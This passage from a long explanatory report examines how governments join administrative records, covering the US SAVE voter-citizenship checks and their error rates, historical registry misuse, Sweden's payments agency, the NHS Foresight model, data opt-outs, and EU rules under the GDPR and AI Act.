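| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 558 dropped from the list after a recheck |
| Boone, Missouri | 74 | 41 dropped from the list after a recheck |

Denton County is an example of why published error rates differ so much. Of the 84 people flagged there, 12 were known to be citizens, or 14%. But staff could settle the status of only 26 people, and 46% of those were citizens. The true rate could be anywhere from 14% to 83%, depending on how many of the other 58 are citizens. Many of them may be citizens who missed the letter or didn't have their papers at hand.

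In the 97 Texas counties that gave data to the journalists, more than 5% of the voters flagged as possible noncitizens proved to be citizens. A later study by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, found a rate of 22% using detailed data from four jurisdictions, according to News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026). Reports on Travis County, Texas, also conflict. The Tribune reported that 11 of the 97 voters flagged there had already proved their citizenship to the state's driver's licence agency, while The Washington Times (2026), citing the county's filing with DHS, put the number at 65.

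The 22% is a share of the people SAVE had flagged, not of all voters. *Federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that states had checked more than 60 million voters by April 2026 and that SAVE had flagged 21,000. If 22% of those were citizens, SAVE wrongly flagged about 4,600 people, or one in 13,000 of the voters checked. Noncitizens on the rolls are so rare that even this few mistakes make up about a fifth of the flags. Nearly all the citizens wrongly flagged were born abroad.

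USCIS reports 98% accuracy for 2025, down from 99% the year before, and has lowered its target to 97%. These figures cover only the manual checks its staff make after a flag, so they don't measure how often the first automatic answer is wrong.

The searches of voter rolls have found few noncitizens. Seven states with about 35 million registered voters reported roughly 4,200, or 0.01%, and that total includes people flagged by mistake. An audit in Utah found 27 among more than 2 million records, and another 25 who were likely noncitizens. In Denton County, all 14 noncitizens found had marked on their forms that they were not citizens, and staff had registered them anyway.

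SAVE may be more useful for finding dead voters, since by March 2026 it had flagged more than 330,000, about 13 times the number it had flagged as potential noncitizens. The Bipartisan Policy Center's researchers concluded that SAVE performs poorly when used alone to determine citizenship but is useful as a first screen (Nissenbaum, 2026, *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable*).

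When joined records flag a voter as a possible noncitizen, the effect depends on what officials do with the flag. Missouri told local officials to make flagged voters temporarily unable to vote before anyone had checked the findings. Texas told counties to remove people who did not reply to a letter. Anthony Nel, a citizen born in South Africa, lost his registration that way and regained it after renewing his passport. As with Robodebt in Australia, people had to disprove an automated inference about themselves.

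### New uses, and a Supreme Court ruling

Flagged voters also face possible criminal investigation. Under the Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2025) notice, officials may not use SAVE information for civil immigration enforcement. The ban does not cover false claims of citizenship when registering to vote, because those are crimes. The Washington Times reports that the department referred more than 20,000 names to its investigators. If a fifth of them were citizens, about 4,000 citizens' names would have gone to investigators because of an outdated file.

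The list of uses keeps growing. The notice describes plans to connect driver's licence records. In March 2026 Trump ordered DHS to use SAVE and other data to compile a list of eligible citizens in each state. Opponents are challenging the order in court. The housing department has proposed relying on SAVE for housing aid. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, objects that the department has given no data on how well SAVE verifies citizenship, although a family could lose its home because of a mistake (EPIC, 2026).

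In June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled the enlarged SAVE unlawful and blocked it. She found that the agencies had knowingly used unreliable citizenship data and lacked authority from Congress to enlarge the system. DHS had published the required notices only after it launched the system and opponents sued. Another judge then ordered DHS to restore access for Florida, Ohio, Iowa and Indiana, The Texas Tribune reported.

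On 25 September the Supreme Court let the government use the system while the case continues. In *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the majority relied on a 1996 immigration law that prevents other laws from restricting the exchange of citizenship information with DHS, and thought it probably overrides the confidentiality rules for Social Security records. The justices accepted that the SSA's file on one of the plaintiffs' members wrongly showed her as a noncitizen. They found that having to prove her citizenship was enough of an injury to bring a case, but not a reason to stop the program.

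The ruling came too late to have much effect on November's elections. Five weeks before the vote, the search for noncitizens had led to no large purges of voter rolls (News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near*, 2026). In *Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program, but It's Not as Big a Deal*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Richer (2026) argues that the program will have little effect on elections and may even slightly improve the rolls.

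### The states and the Social Security Administration

On 30 October 2026 the SSA announced the Client Data System, which combines its records on everyone who has ever had a Social Security number. *'Without the person's consent'* (Gibson, 2026) lists the contents, including addresses, yearly earnings, marriages, citizenship, disability accommodations and the notes that staff type during phone calls. The SSA already held all this in separate systems. It argues that one record will give staff consistent information and speed up claims.

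A disputed provision, Routine Use 17, lets DHS request SSA records to "identify and locate aliens". Democratic attorneys general (23 according to Gibson, 22 according to Illinois) wrote to the SSA on 30 November. They argued that DHS could use the provision to obtain the details of anyone with a Social Security number, including citizens who have never dealt with the immigration system. They asked the SSA to withdraw the provision or limit it to the identity and location of a specific noncitizen whom the US attorney general or the homeland security secretary had asked about.

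The public comment period had just closed with 28 comments, and the sharing provisions were due to take effect when it closed. As of 4 December, the states had raised their objections with the SSA, and there was no report that the agency had changed the plan.

### From records to addresses

Guariglia and Trujillo warn of a single searchable database of everything the government knows, but there is no public evidence that one exists. In May 2025 The New York Times reported that the software company Palantir was helping the administration combine data on Americans. The company denied building a master database. The documented systems mostly send searches between separate databases, as SAVE does. This may make little difference to the person concerned, since an official can see the same facts either way.

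ICE has tools that use joined records to find people to deport. In 2025 it gave Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for a system to select people for deportation and track them. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media described another Palantir tool, called ELITE, based on its user guide and an officer's testimony. ELITE shows possible targets on a map, with a file on each person and a score from 0 to 100 for how likely their address is to be correct. Its data sources include the health department. An officer can therefore search for streets with many targets as well as for one person.

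It remains unclear how many arrests ELITE has led to, how accurate its address scores are, and how many officers have gone to the wrong home. ICE has published no test of the scores.

### Three earlier cases

**The Netherlands, 1940–1945.** Before the German invasion, Dutch municipalities kept a card on every resident that listed their religion. In January 1941 the occupiers ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register, and about 160,000 people did. Officials could check the forms against the population registers and used the addresses to organise deportations. The Nazis murdered about 102,000 of the country's roughly 140,000 Jews, nearly three quarters, compared with about 40% in Belgium and 25% in France.

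Surviving orders, cards and deportation lists show that the Germans used the registers, but how much difference the registers made is harder to establish. Marnix Croes and Peter Tammes found that survival rates varied widely between Dutch municipalities, although all kept similar records, so local policing and chances to hide mattered too. The resistance thought the files were dangerous, and in March 1943 it set fire to Amsterdam's registry and destroyed about 15% of the cards.

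In 1942 and 1943, the United States government sent about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them American citizens, to camps. The historians William Seltzer and Margo Anderson showed that the Census Bureau had given the army tables from the 1940 census that counted Japanese Americans in areas as small as a city block. The tables contained no names, but the army could use them to find where Japanese Americans lived. The bureau's director apologised in 2000.

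Seltzer and Anderson later found documents showing that in 1943 the bureau also gave the Treasury the names and addresses of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. Congress had suspended the census's confidentiality rules the year before. No document has proved that the bureau handed over names on the West Coast, where most of the removals took place.

Since about 2016, police in Xinjiang, in western China, have used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines identity, vehicle, health and other state records with data from cameras and checkpoints. Human Rights Watch obtained the police's phone app and had its code analysed in 2019. The app flagged people for officers to investigate if they used too much electricity, avoided their neighbours or left the area where they were registered.

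According to a leaked bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them (64%) to "education and training" camps and detained another 706 on criminal charges. The Chinese government calls the leaked papers fabricated and describes the camps as vocational schools. The bulletin, the app's code and former residents' testimony are separate sources that agree, which is strong evidence that the platform helped select people for detention.

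### What machine learning changes

None of these cases needed machine learning. Dutch clerks used cards, the Census Bureau used punched cards, and the Xinjiang app relied largely on simple if-then rules. Machine learning makes three parts of the work easier.

A government can match files that share no identity number. Americans have long resisted a national ID, partly to make this kind of linking difficult, but New York has linked school and health files without one. Better matching could have helped Elena, because DHS might have found her naturalisation record without the immigration number. This kind of matching would also link some people to the wrong record.

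A model can also rank a whole population at once. Investigators used to start with a tip or a suspect, and the work each case required limited how many people they could look into. Scoring 260 million adults with a model costs little more than scoring a thousand. If the model wrongly flagged only 0.1% of them, that would be 260,000 people. Staff would still have time to visit only a few of those flagged, but the others would remain on the list.

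Finally, language models let staff who are not analysts search the records in plain language. An officer could ask for everyone in a district who was born abroad, claims a benefit and moved last year. Previously, an analyst had to write that query and might have spotted an error or refused. Language models got many queries wrong in the Dutch test on official statistics, and an officer who cannot read a query cannot easily tell whether it is faulty. But software can log every question, which makes misuse easier to trace than with a card index, provided that someone outside the department reads the logs.

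### Sweden's payments agency

Sweden uses a narrower form of record-joining to fight fraud. A government commission estimated in 2019 that the welfare system wrongly paid out about 18 billion kronor a year. Parliament then passed laws creating the Swedish Payments Agency, which opened in January 2024. The laws set out the agency's tasks and which bodies must send it data.

The agency compares payments from different parts of the welfare system. For example, a man might draw sickness benefit from one body and unemployment benefit from another for the same weeks. Each payment looks correct on its own, and only someone who can see both will notice the conflict. The agency can investigate, but it passes its findings to the body that made the payment, which decides whether to claim the money back.

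Unlike the enlarged SAVE, the Swedish system had a specific law before it had the data. People can see from it what the agency may do, but a legal mandate alone doesn't make an agency's choice of cases accurate or fair, as the social insurance agency's parental-benefit model showed. The law on the payments agency also doesn't prevent wider sharing under other laws. Since April 2024, a separate law has required benefit agencies, municipalities and other bodies to give police information on request.

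## Who decides what the records may be used for?

Usually, a law sets broad limits, officials decide the rest, and the people in the records have little say. Sweden's payments agency, by contrast, works under a law written for it. The main safeguards are a rule against using records for new purposes, a ban on statistics offices passing personal data back to other agencies, secure environments with checks on results, opt-outs, and public lists of the algorithms that agencies use. Foresight, an AI model trained on the health records of about 57 million people in England, has tested most of these safeguards.

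### New uses for old records

Purpose limitation is the legal principle that data collected for one purpose may not be freely used for another. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an agency that wants to reuse records must either rely on a law that permits it or show that the new purpose is compatible with the old one. Compatibility depends on how closely the purposes are related, how sensitive the data are, what people would expect, and how the reuse could affect them. A hospital could use its appointment records to plan staffing, but it would need a law that permits it to share them with benefit investigators.

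The GDPR treats research and statistics as compatible with the purpose the data were originally collected for, if researchers protect the data, for example with pseudonyms. This covers training a model on tax records, but an agency needs a separate legal basis to use the model afterwards to score taxpayers.

A parliament can override purpose limitation by authorising a new use, although courts can rule against such a law, as a Dutch court did with the SyRI legislation. Purpose limitation also offers little protection when the original purpose is so broad that almost any use fits it.

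The US Privacy Act of 1974 bars federal agencies from disclosing a person's record without written consent, with about a dozen exceptions. One lets an agency give records stripped of identifying details to someone who promises in writing to use them only for statistical research. The broadest is for a "routine use", which must be compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. Each agency writes its own list of routine uses, and must publish additions and allow 30 days for comment. The Social Security provision that lets immigration officials ask for help in locating people is one of these routine uses. The Act protects only citizens and permanent residents.

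Under the computer matching rules Congress added in 1988, two agencies that want to compare files to check benefit claims must first sign an agreement and have a review board approve it. An agency cannot cut someone's benefit because of a match until it has verified the information independently and given the person a chance to reply, a requirement Australia's Robodebt would have failed. The rules exempt matches for research, as long as nobody uses the results to make decisions about particular people. They mainly concern federal benefits and federal employees, so they leave out many other comparisons.

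### Records that cannot come back

Statistics offices receive tax, benefit and health files from other agencies, but they must not send individual records back. Dutch law lets Statistics Netherlands use the files only for statistics. Danish law forbids anyone who holds data for research or statistics from later using them for another purpose. A statistician who noticed that a family's declared income was too low to pay for its house could not tell the tax office.

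A legislature can repeal or suspend this rule, and the US Congress suspended its version for the census in 1942. The rule also doesn't cover what a model learns from people's records. Suppose researchers train a model on a statistics office's linked files to predict benefit fraud, and the office lets them take the model away. A benefits agency could then run it on its own claimants. No one's records would go back to the agency, but it would be acting on patterns from data it had no right to see.

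### How three countries let researchers in

Denmark, Finland and the Netherlands all keep pseudonymised records in secure environments, but they divide the decisions differently:

| | Denmark | Finland | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants access | Statistics Denmark for its own registers, the health data authority for others | Findata, for health and social data from several sources | Statistics Netherlands |
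| Who can get it | Researchers at approved Danish institutions | Applicants with a purpose listed in law, such as research | Approved research institutions, including some abroad |
| How results leave | Researchers export summaries, which the office logs and spot-checks | Findata verifies that results are anonymous | Staff check results before release |

Denmark relies on institutions to supervise their own researchers, and an institution risks losing access if one of them breaks the rules. This saves time, but a spot check may find a mistake only after a researcher has exported the results. In the Netherlands, staff check every table before release, which can prevent a leak but makes researchers wait. In Finland, a project can get records from several health bodies with one permit, although researchers have complained about the fees and delays at Findata, which issues the permits.

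The EU has adopted a model close to Finland's. Its European Health Data Space regulation entered into force in March 2025, and most of its rules on reusing health records will apply from 26 March 2029. Each member state will then need a body that grants permits for listed purposes, which include research and the training of algorithms. The regulation forbids using the data to target advertising or to make decisions that harm a person, such as refusing them insurance or a job. Only anonymous data may leave the secure environments.

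### What an output check can miss

British secure environments typically give researchers a virtual desktop on which they can analyse the data but not download them, as *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud* (2019) describes. The protection depends on how the operator sets up the environment. According to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, UK Biobank's platform had a function that let researchers download all the data, and copies appeared online. medConfidential campaigns for the confidentiality of medical records and is a fierce critic of UK Biobank.

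Two tables that each pass the usual check for very small groups can together reveal private information about one person. Suppose a researcher exports a table showing that 41 people aged 18 to 65 in a town have HIV, and a month later another researcher exports one showing 40 aged 18 to 64. Anyone with both tables knows that exactly one 65-year-old in the town has HIV. To catch this, a checker would have to compare each new table with everything the environment has already released.

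### May a trained model leave?

A trained model is harder to check for information about individuals than a table is. Some types of model contain their training data. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, makes predictions by looking up the most similar people in its training set, so exporting the model also exports the training records. A transformer's weights may hold a lot of information about individuals, as in the model fine-tuned on doctors' notes, or very little, and a checker cannot tell which by reading the weights.

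In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's data protection authorities, said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of someone extracting personal data from it, directly or by asking it questions, is insignificant. The developer has to show this for each model. The bodies that issue permits under the European Health Data Space will therefore need to decide whether a set of weights meets this standard.

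Health Data Research UK, a national research institute, lists a project on semi-automated checking of outputs, including AI models, and another on guidelines for releasing models from secure environments.

medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) argues that researchers should test a model inside the research environment and take out only what they have learned, not the weights. Its example is the British trial which found that dexamethasone, a steroid, helped certain patients with Covid-19. Doctors could act on that finding without a model. But a model that estimates a patient's risk of a thousand diseases cannot be summed up so briefly. To use it, a hospital would need either a copy of the weights or a way to send patients' records into an environment built for research.

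An agency that keeps a model's weights inside its own systems can still change its mind about how the model is used. It can withdraw a researcher's access in a day, whereas it could not recall a file that people had already copied. NHS England used this power with Foresight.

### Foresight's design

Researchers at University College London and King's College London built Foresight in the secure environment run by NHS England, the body in charge of the English health service. The records run from November 2018 to December 2023. Ellershaw's slides, *Foresight*, describe a transformer with 243 million parameters that uses the architecture of Meta's Llama language models but was trained from scratch. Training took four days on eight graphics processors. The model has roughly four parameters for each person in the data, a ratio about as low as Delphi-2M's.

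Foresight continues a patient's history one token at a time, like the Italian model of careers. Its vocabulary of 40,000 tokens covers fixed facts, the date, the patient's age, and coded events such as diagnoses and operations. To estimate a risk, a program has the model generate many possible futures for the same patient and calculates the share that contain the event. If 30 of 1,000 futures include a stroke within a year, the estimated risk is 3%.

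The published descriptions of the data disagree:

| Source | People | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Slides | 57 million | about 8 billion |
| NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* | 57 million | over 10 billion |
| Poster, Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues' *Foresight-SDE* | 51 million | 13 billion |

The slides report eight datasets, but the project's entry in a public register, HDR UK's *Foresight*, lists 29, including mental health, maternity and GP records. Perhaps the model was trained on eight datasets and the team had access to 29. The difference matters because researchers are expected under data protection law to use no more data than they need. medConfidential says that the environment had no internal barriers between one project's data and another's.

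### How accurate is it?

Nobody outside the project knows. The slides describe a thorough plan to predict about 1,500 diseases, check the results by age, sex and ethnicity, and compare the model with a logistic regression that only counts events, but they contain no results.

The team posted a preprint in August 2026, which medConfidential says confirms that there is "no evidence of success". According to the passage the group quotes, the researchers had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full training data, and run their first evaluations by the time NHS England paused the project. They had not yet asked to export the results, so the preprint contains no accuracy figures. The group is right that the team has published no evidence that the national model works, but the preprint does not show that the model failed.

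The claims made at the launch look premature because no results have been published. NHS England's case study states that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits for healthcare delivery". King's College London was more cautious, saying in its press release that the predictions could enable earlier treatment and pointing to a smaller model tested at two London hospital trusts.

*Foresight* (2022) first described that earlier model, which learned from medical terms that software had extracted from patients' records, including doctors' notes. According to the 2024 version in The Lancet Digital Health, the model's ten most likely predictions included the patient's next disorder 68% of the time at King's College Hospital and 76% at a mental health trust. Five clinicians reviewed its predictions for 34 invented patients and judged the top one relevant in 33 cases. Allowing ten predictions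 makes the first test lenient, and a prediction judged relevant may still be wrong.

These results can't be carried over to the national model, which uses only codes. *Large Language Models for Medical Forecasting* (2024) identifies two weaknesses of the earlier version: it had no information about the context in which a doctor had mentioned a condition, and it had no medical knowledge before training. The national model also had no medical knowledge before training, but it was trained on far more patients.

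### Data collected for Covid-19

In 2020 the health service began collecting the coded GP histories of patients across England for research on Covid-19, which family doctors agreed to as an emergency measure. On 29 May 2025, a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners, which had not known that Foresight was using the GP data, wrote to NHS England. The committee asked it to refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, and to stop processing the data in the meantime. NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer carried out a review (Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, 2025).

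Descriptions of Foresight differ on whether it was Covid-19 research. Its full title mentions the pandemic, the data were available only for Covid-19 research according to the slides, and one test was to predict illness in the 30 days after an infection. But according to its register entry, the project would also identify people at high risk of any disease and simulate trials of medicines. Chris Tomlinson, a lead researcher, told The Independent that the team was also testing predictions of death, hospital admission and more than 1,000 conditions. One of the three aims in the slides is to stimulate debate about using NHS data for all patient care. The pandemic's "indirect" effects could include almost any illness between 2020 and 2023, so a promise to study only Covid-19 excluded very little.

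It is also disputed who approved the project. NHS England said that a group representing GPs had reviewed the data-sharing agreement. medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the regulator, notes that the minutes record reviews in June 2020 and July 2021. Foresight was approved in December 2023. Both statements can be true, because the GPs reviewed a broad agreement on heart disease and Covid-19, and the AI project came under it later. Under HDR UK's written procedure, its own board approved such projects. In June 2025, NHS England's independent advisory group reviewed HDR UK's other pending projects and, according to medConfidential, did not support most of them.

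According to medConfidential, the regulator found that NHS England, not HDR UK, was responsible for the data, so the complaint against HDR UK lapsed. The group thinks this was wrong, citing the preprint's instruction to contact HDR UK's data centre first for access. A contact address is weak evidence of who made the decisions, but the board's power to approve projects is stronger evidence.

Foresight was still paused when medConfidential wrote about the preprint in 2026, and there is no report that it has restarted. The secure environment worked, since the model and its predictions never left it and NHS England could stop the project at once. The approval process had failed earlier, by letting a broad agreement cover a new kind of project that the doctors had not considered.

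The rules on GP data have since loosened. In 2026 the government issued a new Direction that, according to medConfidential, allows the pandemic data to be reused. The Times reports that NHS England has taken over legal liability for passing on the GP records of people in UK Biobank and similar studies, a liability GPs had been reluctant to accept. Unlike the patients in Foresight's data, who were not asked, those people had agreed to take part.

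### Opting out

Patients in England can register an opt-out with their GP that stops the practice from sharing their records for purposes other than their care. A separate national data opt-out covers confidential information used for research and planning across the health service.

The pandemic collection left out people with a GP opt-out, but NHS England did not apply the national opt-out because the rules made an exception for the emergency. People who had registered only the national opt-out could therefore be in Foresight's training data. medConfidential accepts the exception for genuine pandemic research, so whether Foresight should have left these people out also depends on whether it was such research, which is disputed.

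NHS England also does not apply the opt-out to de-identified records. These records are still personal data under UK law if someone could link them back to a person. Michael Chapman, the NHS official overseeing the data, acknowledged that with rich health data it is very hard to be completely certain that nobody could be identified (DESIblitz).

*Nudging Consent and the New Opt Out System* (2024) explains that English common law obliges the health service to keep patients' information confidential, but a 2006 Act lets the health secretary make regulations that override this duty for defined medical purposes.

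Respecting opt-outs would probably reduce a national model's accuracy only slightly. If 5% of people in England opted out, 54 million would remain, and the Dutch model of births hardly improved beyond 100,000. The greater risk is bias. If people from one ethnic group opt out far more often than others, the members who remain may be healthier or more trusting than those who left, and more data on other groups would not correct the error. Planners counting patients with a rare disease would also lose cases they cannot replace.

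The statistics offices of Denmark and the Netherlands offer no general opt-out from register research, which is one reason their data cover nearly everyone. From 2029 the European Health Data Space will give people in all EU countries the right to opt out of the reuse of their health records. Member states may override this right for some purposes of important public interest.

### Palantir and public trust

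In England, Palantir's reputation has become a reason to opt out of sharing health data. The company supplies the Federated Data Platform, which connects hospital data to help manage appointments and resources, under a contract worth about $440 million (Digital Journal's *UK fears grow over AI giant Palantir's health service deal*, 2026). It also sells software to the US immigration service for finding people to deport.

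The health minister James Frith wrote to a parliamentary committee in August 2026 that he was concerned about mistrust of Palantir. Stanciuc (2026) reports his figures in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out*. About 20,000 people opted out when the government announced the Palantir platform in 2023, and about 60,000 more in the four months before his letter. Frith attributes the recent rise, which amounts to 0.1% of England's population, to media interest. In 2021, a plan to collect GP records centrally drove the opt-out rate from below 1% to above 5%, which would be more than two million people.

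One concern is who can see the data. The National Data Guardian, who advises the health service on confidentiality, asked how Palantir's staff had gained access to patient data. NHS England replied that three Palantir engineers had administrator access to the national system, and that another 33 from various suppliers had more limited access as of 15 June 2026. It said it remained in control of the data. David Strain, writing for the British Medical Association, argues more broadly in *AI, private platforms, and the risk to NHS data sovereignty* (2026) that whoever controls the data AI learns from also controls the resulting knowledge.

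Surveys show broad support for using health data, with conditions. In *A State of the Nation* (2026), Understanding Patient Data, a British programme that studies attitudes to health data, reports a poll of 1,279 people. Forty per cent were comfortable with their own data being used, 49% said it depended on the situation, and 11% were not comfortable. Between July 2025 and May 2026, the share confident that the NHS has strong protections for health data fell from 58% to 52%. If the earlier poll was of similar size, chance would rarely produce a drop this large.

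Trust also depends on who holds the records. In a 2023 survey of 7,100 people, 69% trusted their GP practice with their data and 34% trusted national government. Programmes that move records from GPs to national bodies therefore move them from the holder people trust most to one they trust much less. Among the 2026 respondents, 35% supported the NHS working with technology companies to make better use of patient data, and 47% supported it working with research organisations. Many people are judging a system they know little about, since 61% in the 2023 survey said they knew "very little" or "nothing at all" about how the NHS uses data.

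### Decisions about individuals

The GDPR also limits what an agency may do with a prediction. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. National law can allow such decisions if it includes safeguards.

Agencies often reply that a person makes the final decision. The EU's top court narrowed that defence in December 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if whoever receives the score relies heavily on it. If caseworkers almost always stop a payment when a score is high, the score counts as the decision. It is less clear whether being picked for an investigation is serious enough for the rule to apply, and Sweden's social insurance agency argued that it was not in the case of its parental-benefit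 model. In February 2025 the same court ruled that people are entitled to a meaningful explanation of how a system used their data to reach a result. Britain, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, loosened its version of Article 22 in a 2025 Act.

The EU's AI Act adds rules for the systems themselves:

| Rule | Date it applies |
|---|---|
| Ban on social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for new high-risk systems, including those for public benefits | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
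| Duties for older high-risk systems that public authorities use | 2 August 2030 |

EU lawmakers agreed on the postponement in May 2026. The EU AI Act bans social scoring, which means rating people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics, then treating them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. The ban does not cover predicting benefit fraud from a person's benefit history. Under the European Commission's guidelines, however, it could cover a welfare agency that predicts fraud from irrelevant facts, such as a spouse's nationality or behaviour on social media.

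A system counts as high-risk if an authority uses it to assess whether people are eligible for benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. An agency might argue that a model that only selects claims for investigation does none of these, and courts have yet to decide. An authority using a high-risk system must assess its effect on people's rights, have trained staff oversee it, and tell people that it is in use. The long deadline for older systems gives agencies a reason to keep them unchanged.

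### Does the government know what it uses?

Outsiders can challenge a model only if they know it exists. The Dutch Algorithm Register, which lists Amsterdam's and Rotterdam's abandoned fraud models, lets anyone look up which algorithms a public body uses and for what purpose. But Dutch agencies have not had to register every algorithm. In October 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that 70 government organisations had told it about 433 AI systems, and only 5% of those systems were in the register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems.

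Britain made its register compulsory for central government departments in 2024, but a parliamentary committee found that it had only 33 entries in January 2025. The public learned of the bias in the Universal Credit fraud model through a freedom of information request.

A register also depends on how agencies describe their systems. Foresight had a public entry more than a year before the doctors objected, but it was in a catalogue of research projects that few GPs would have had reason to search. An accurate entry can also be uninformative if it leaves out error rates for different groups, the figures that revealed the problems in Sweden's model.

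When the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems begin, public authorities in the EU will have to register those systems in a central database. The Act's high-risk list does not include models used to select taxpayers for audit, so agencies could use them without registering them.
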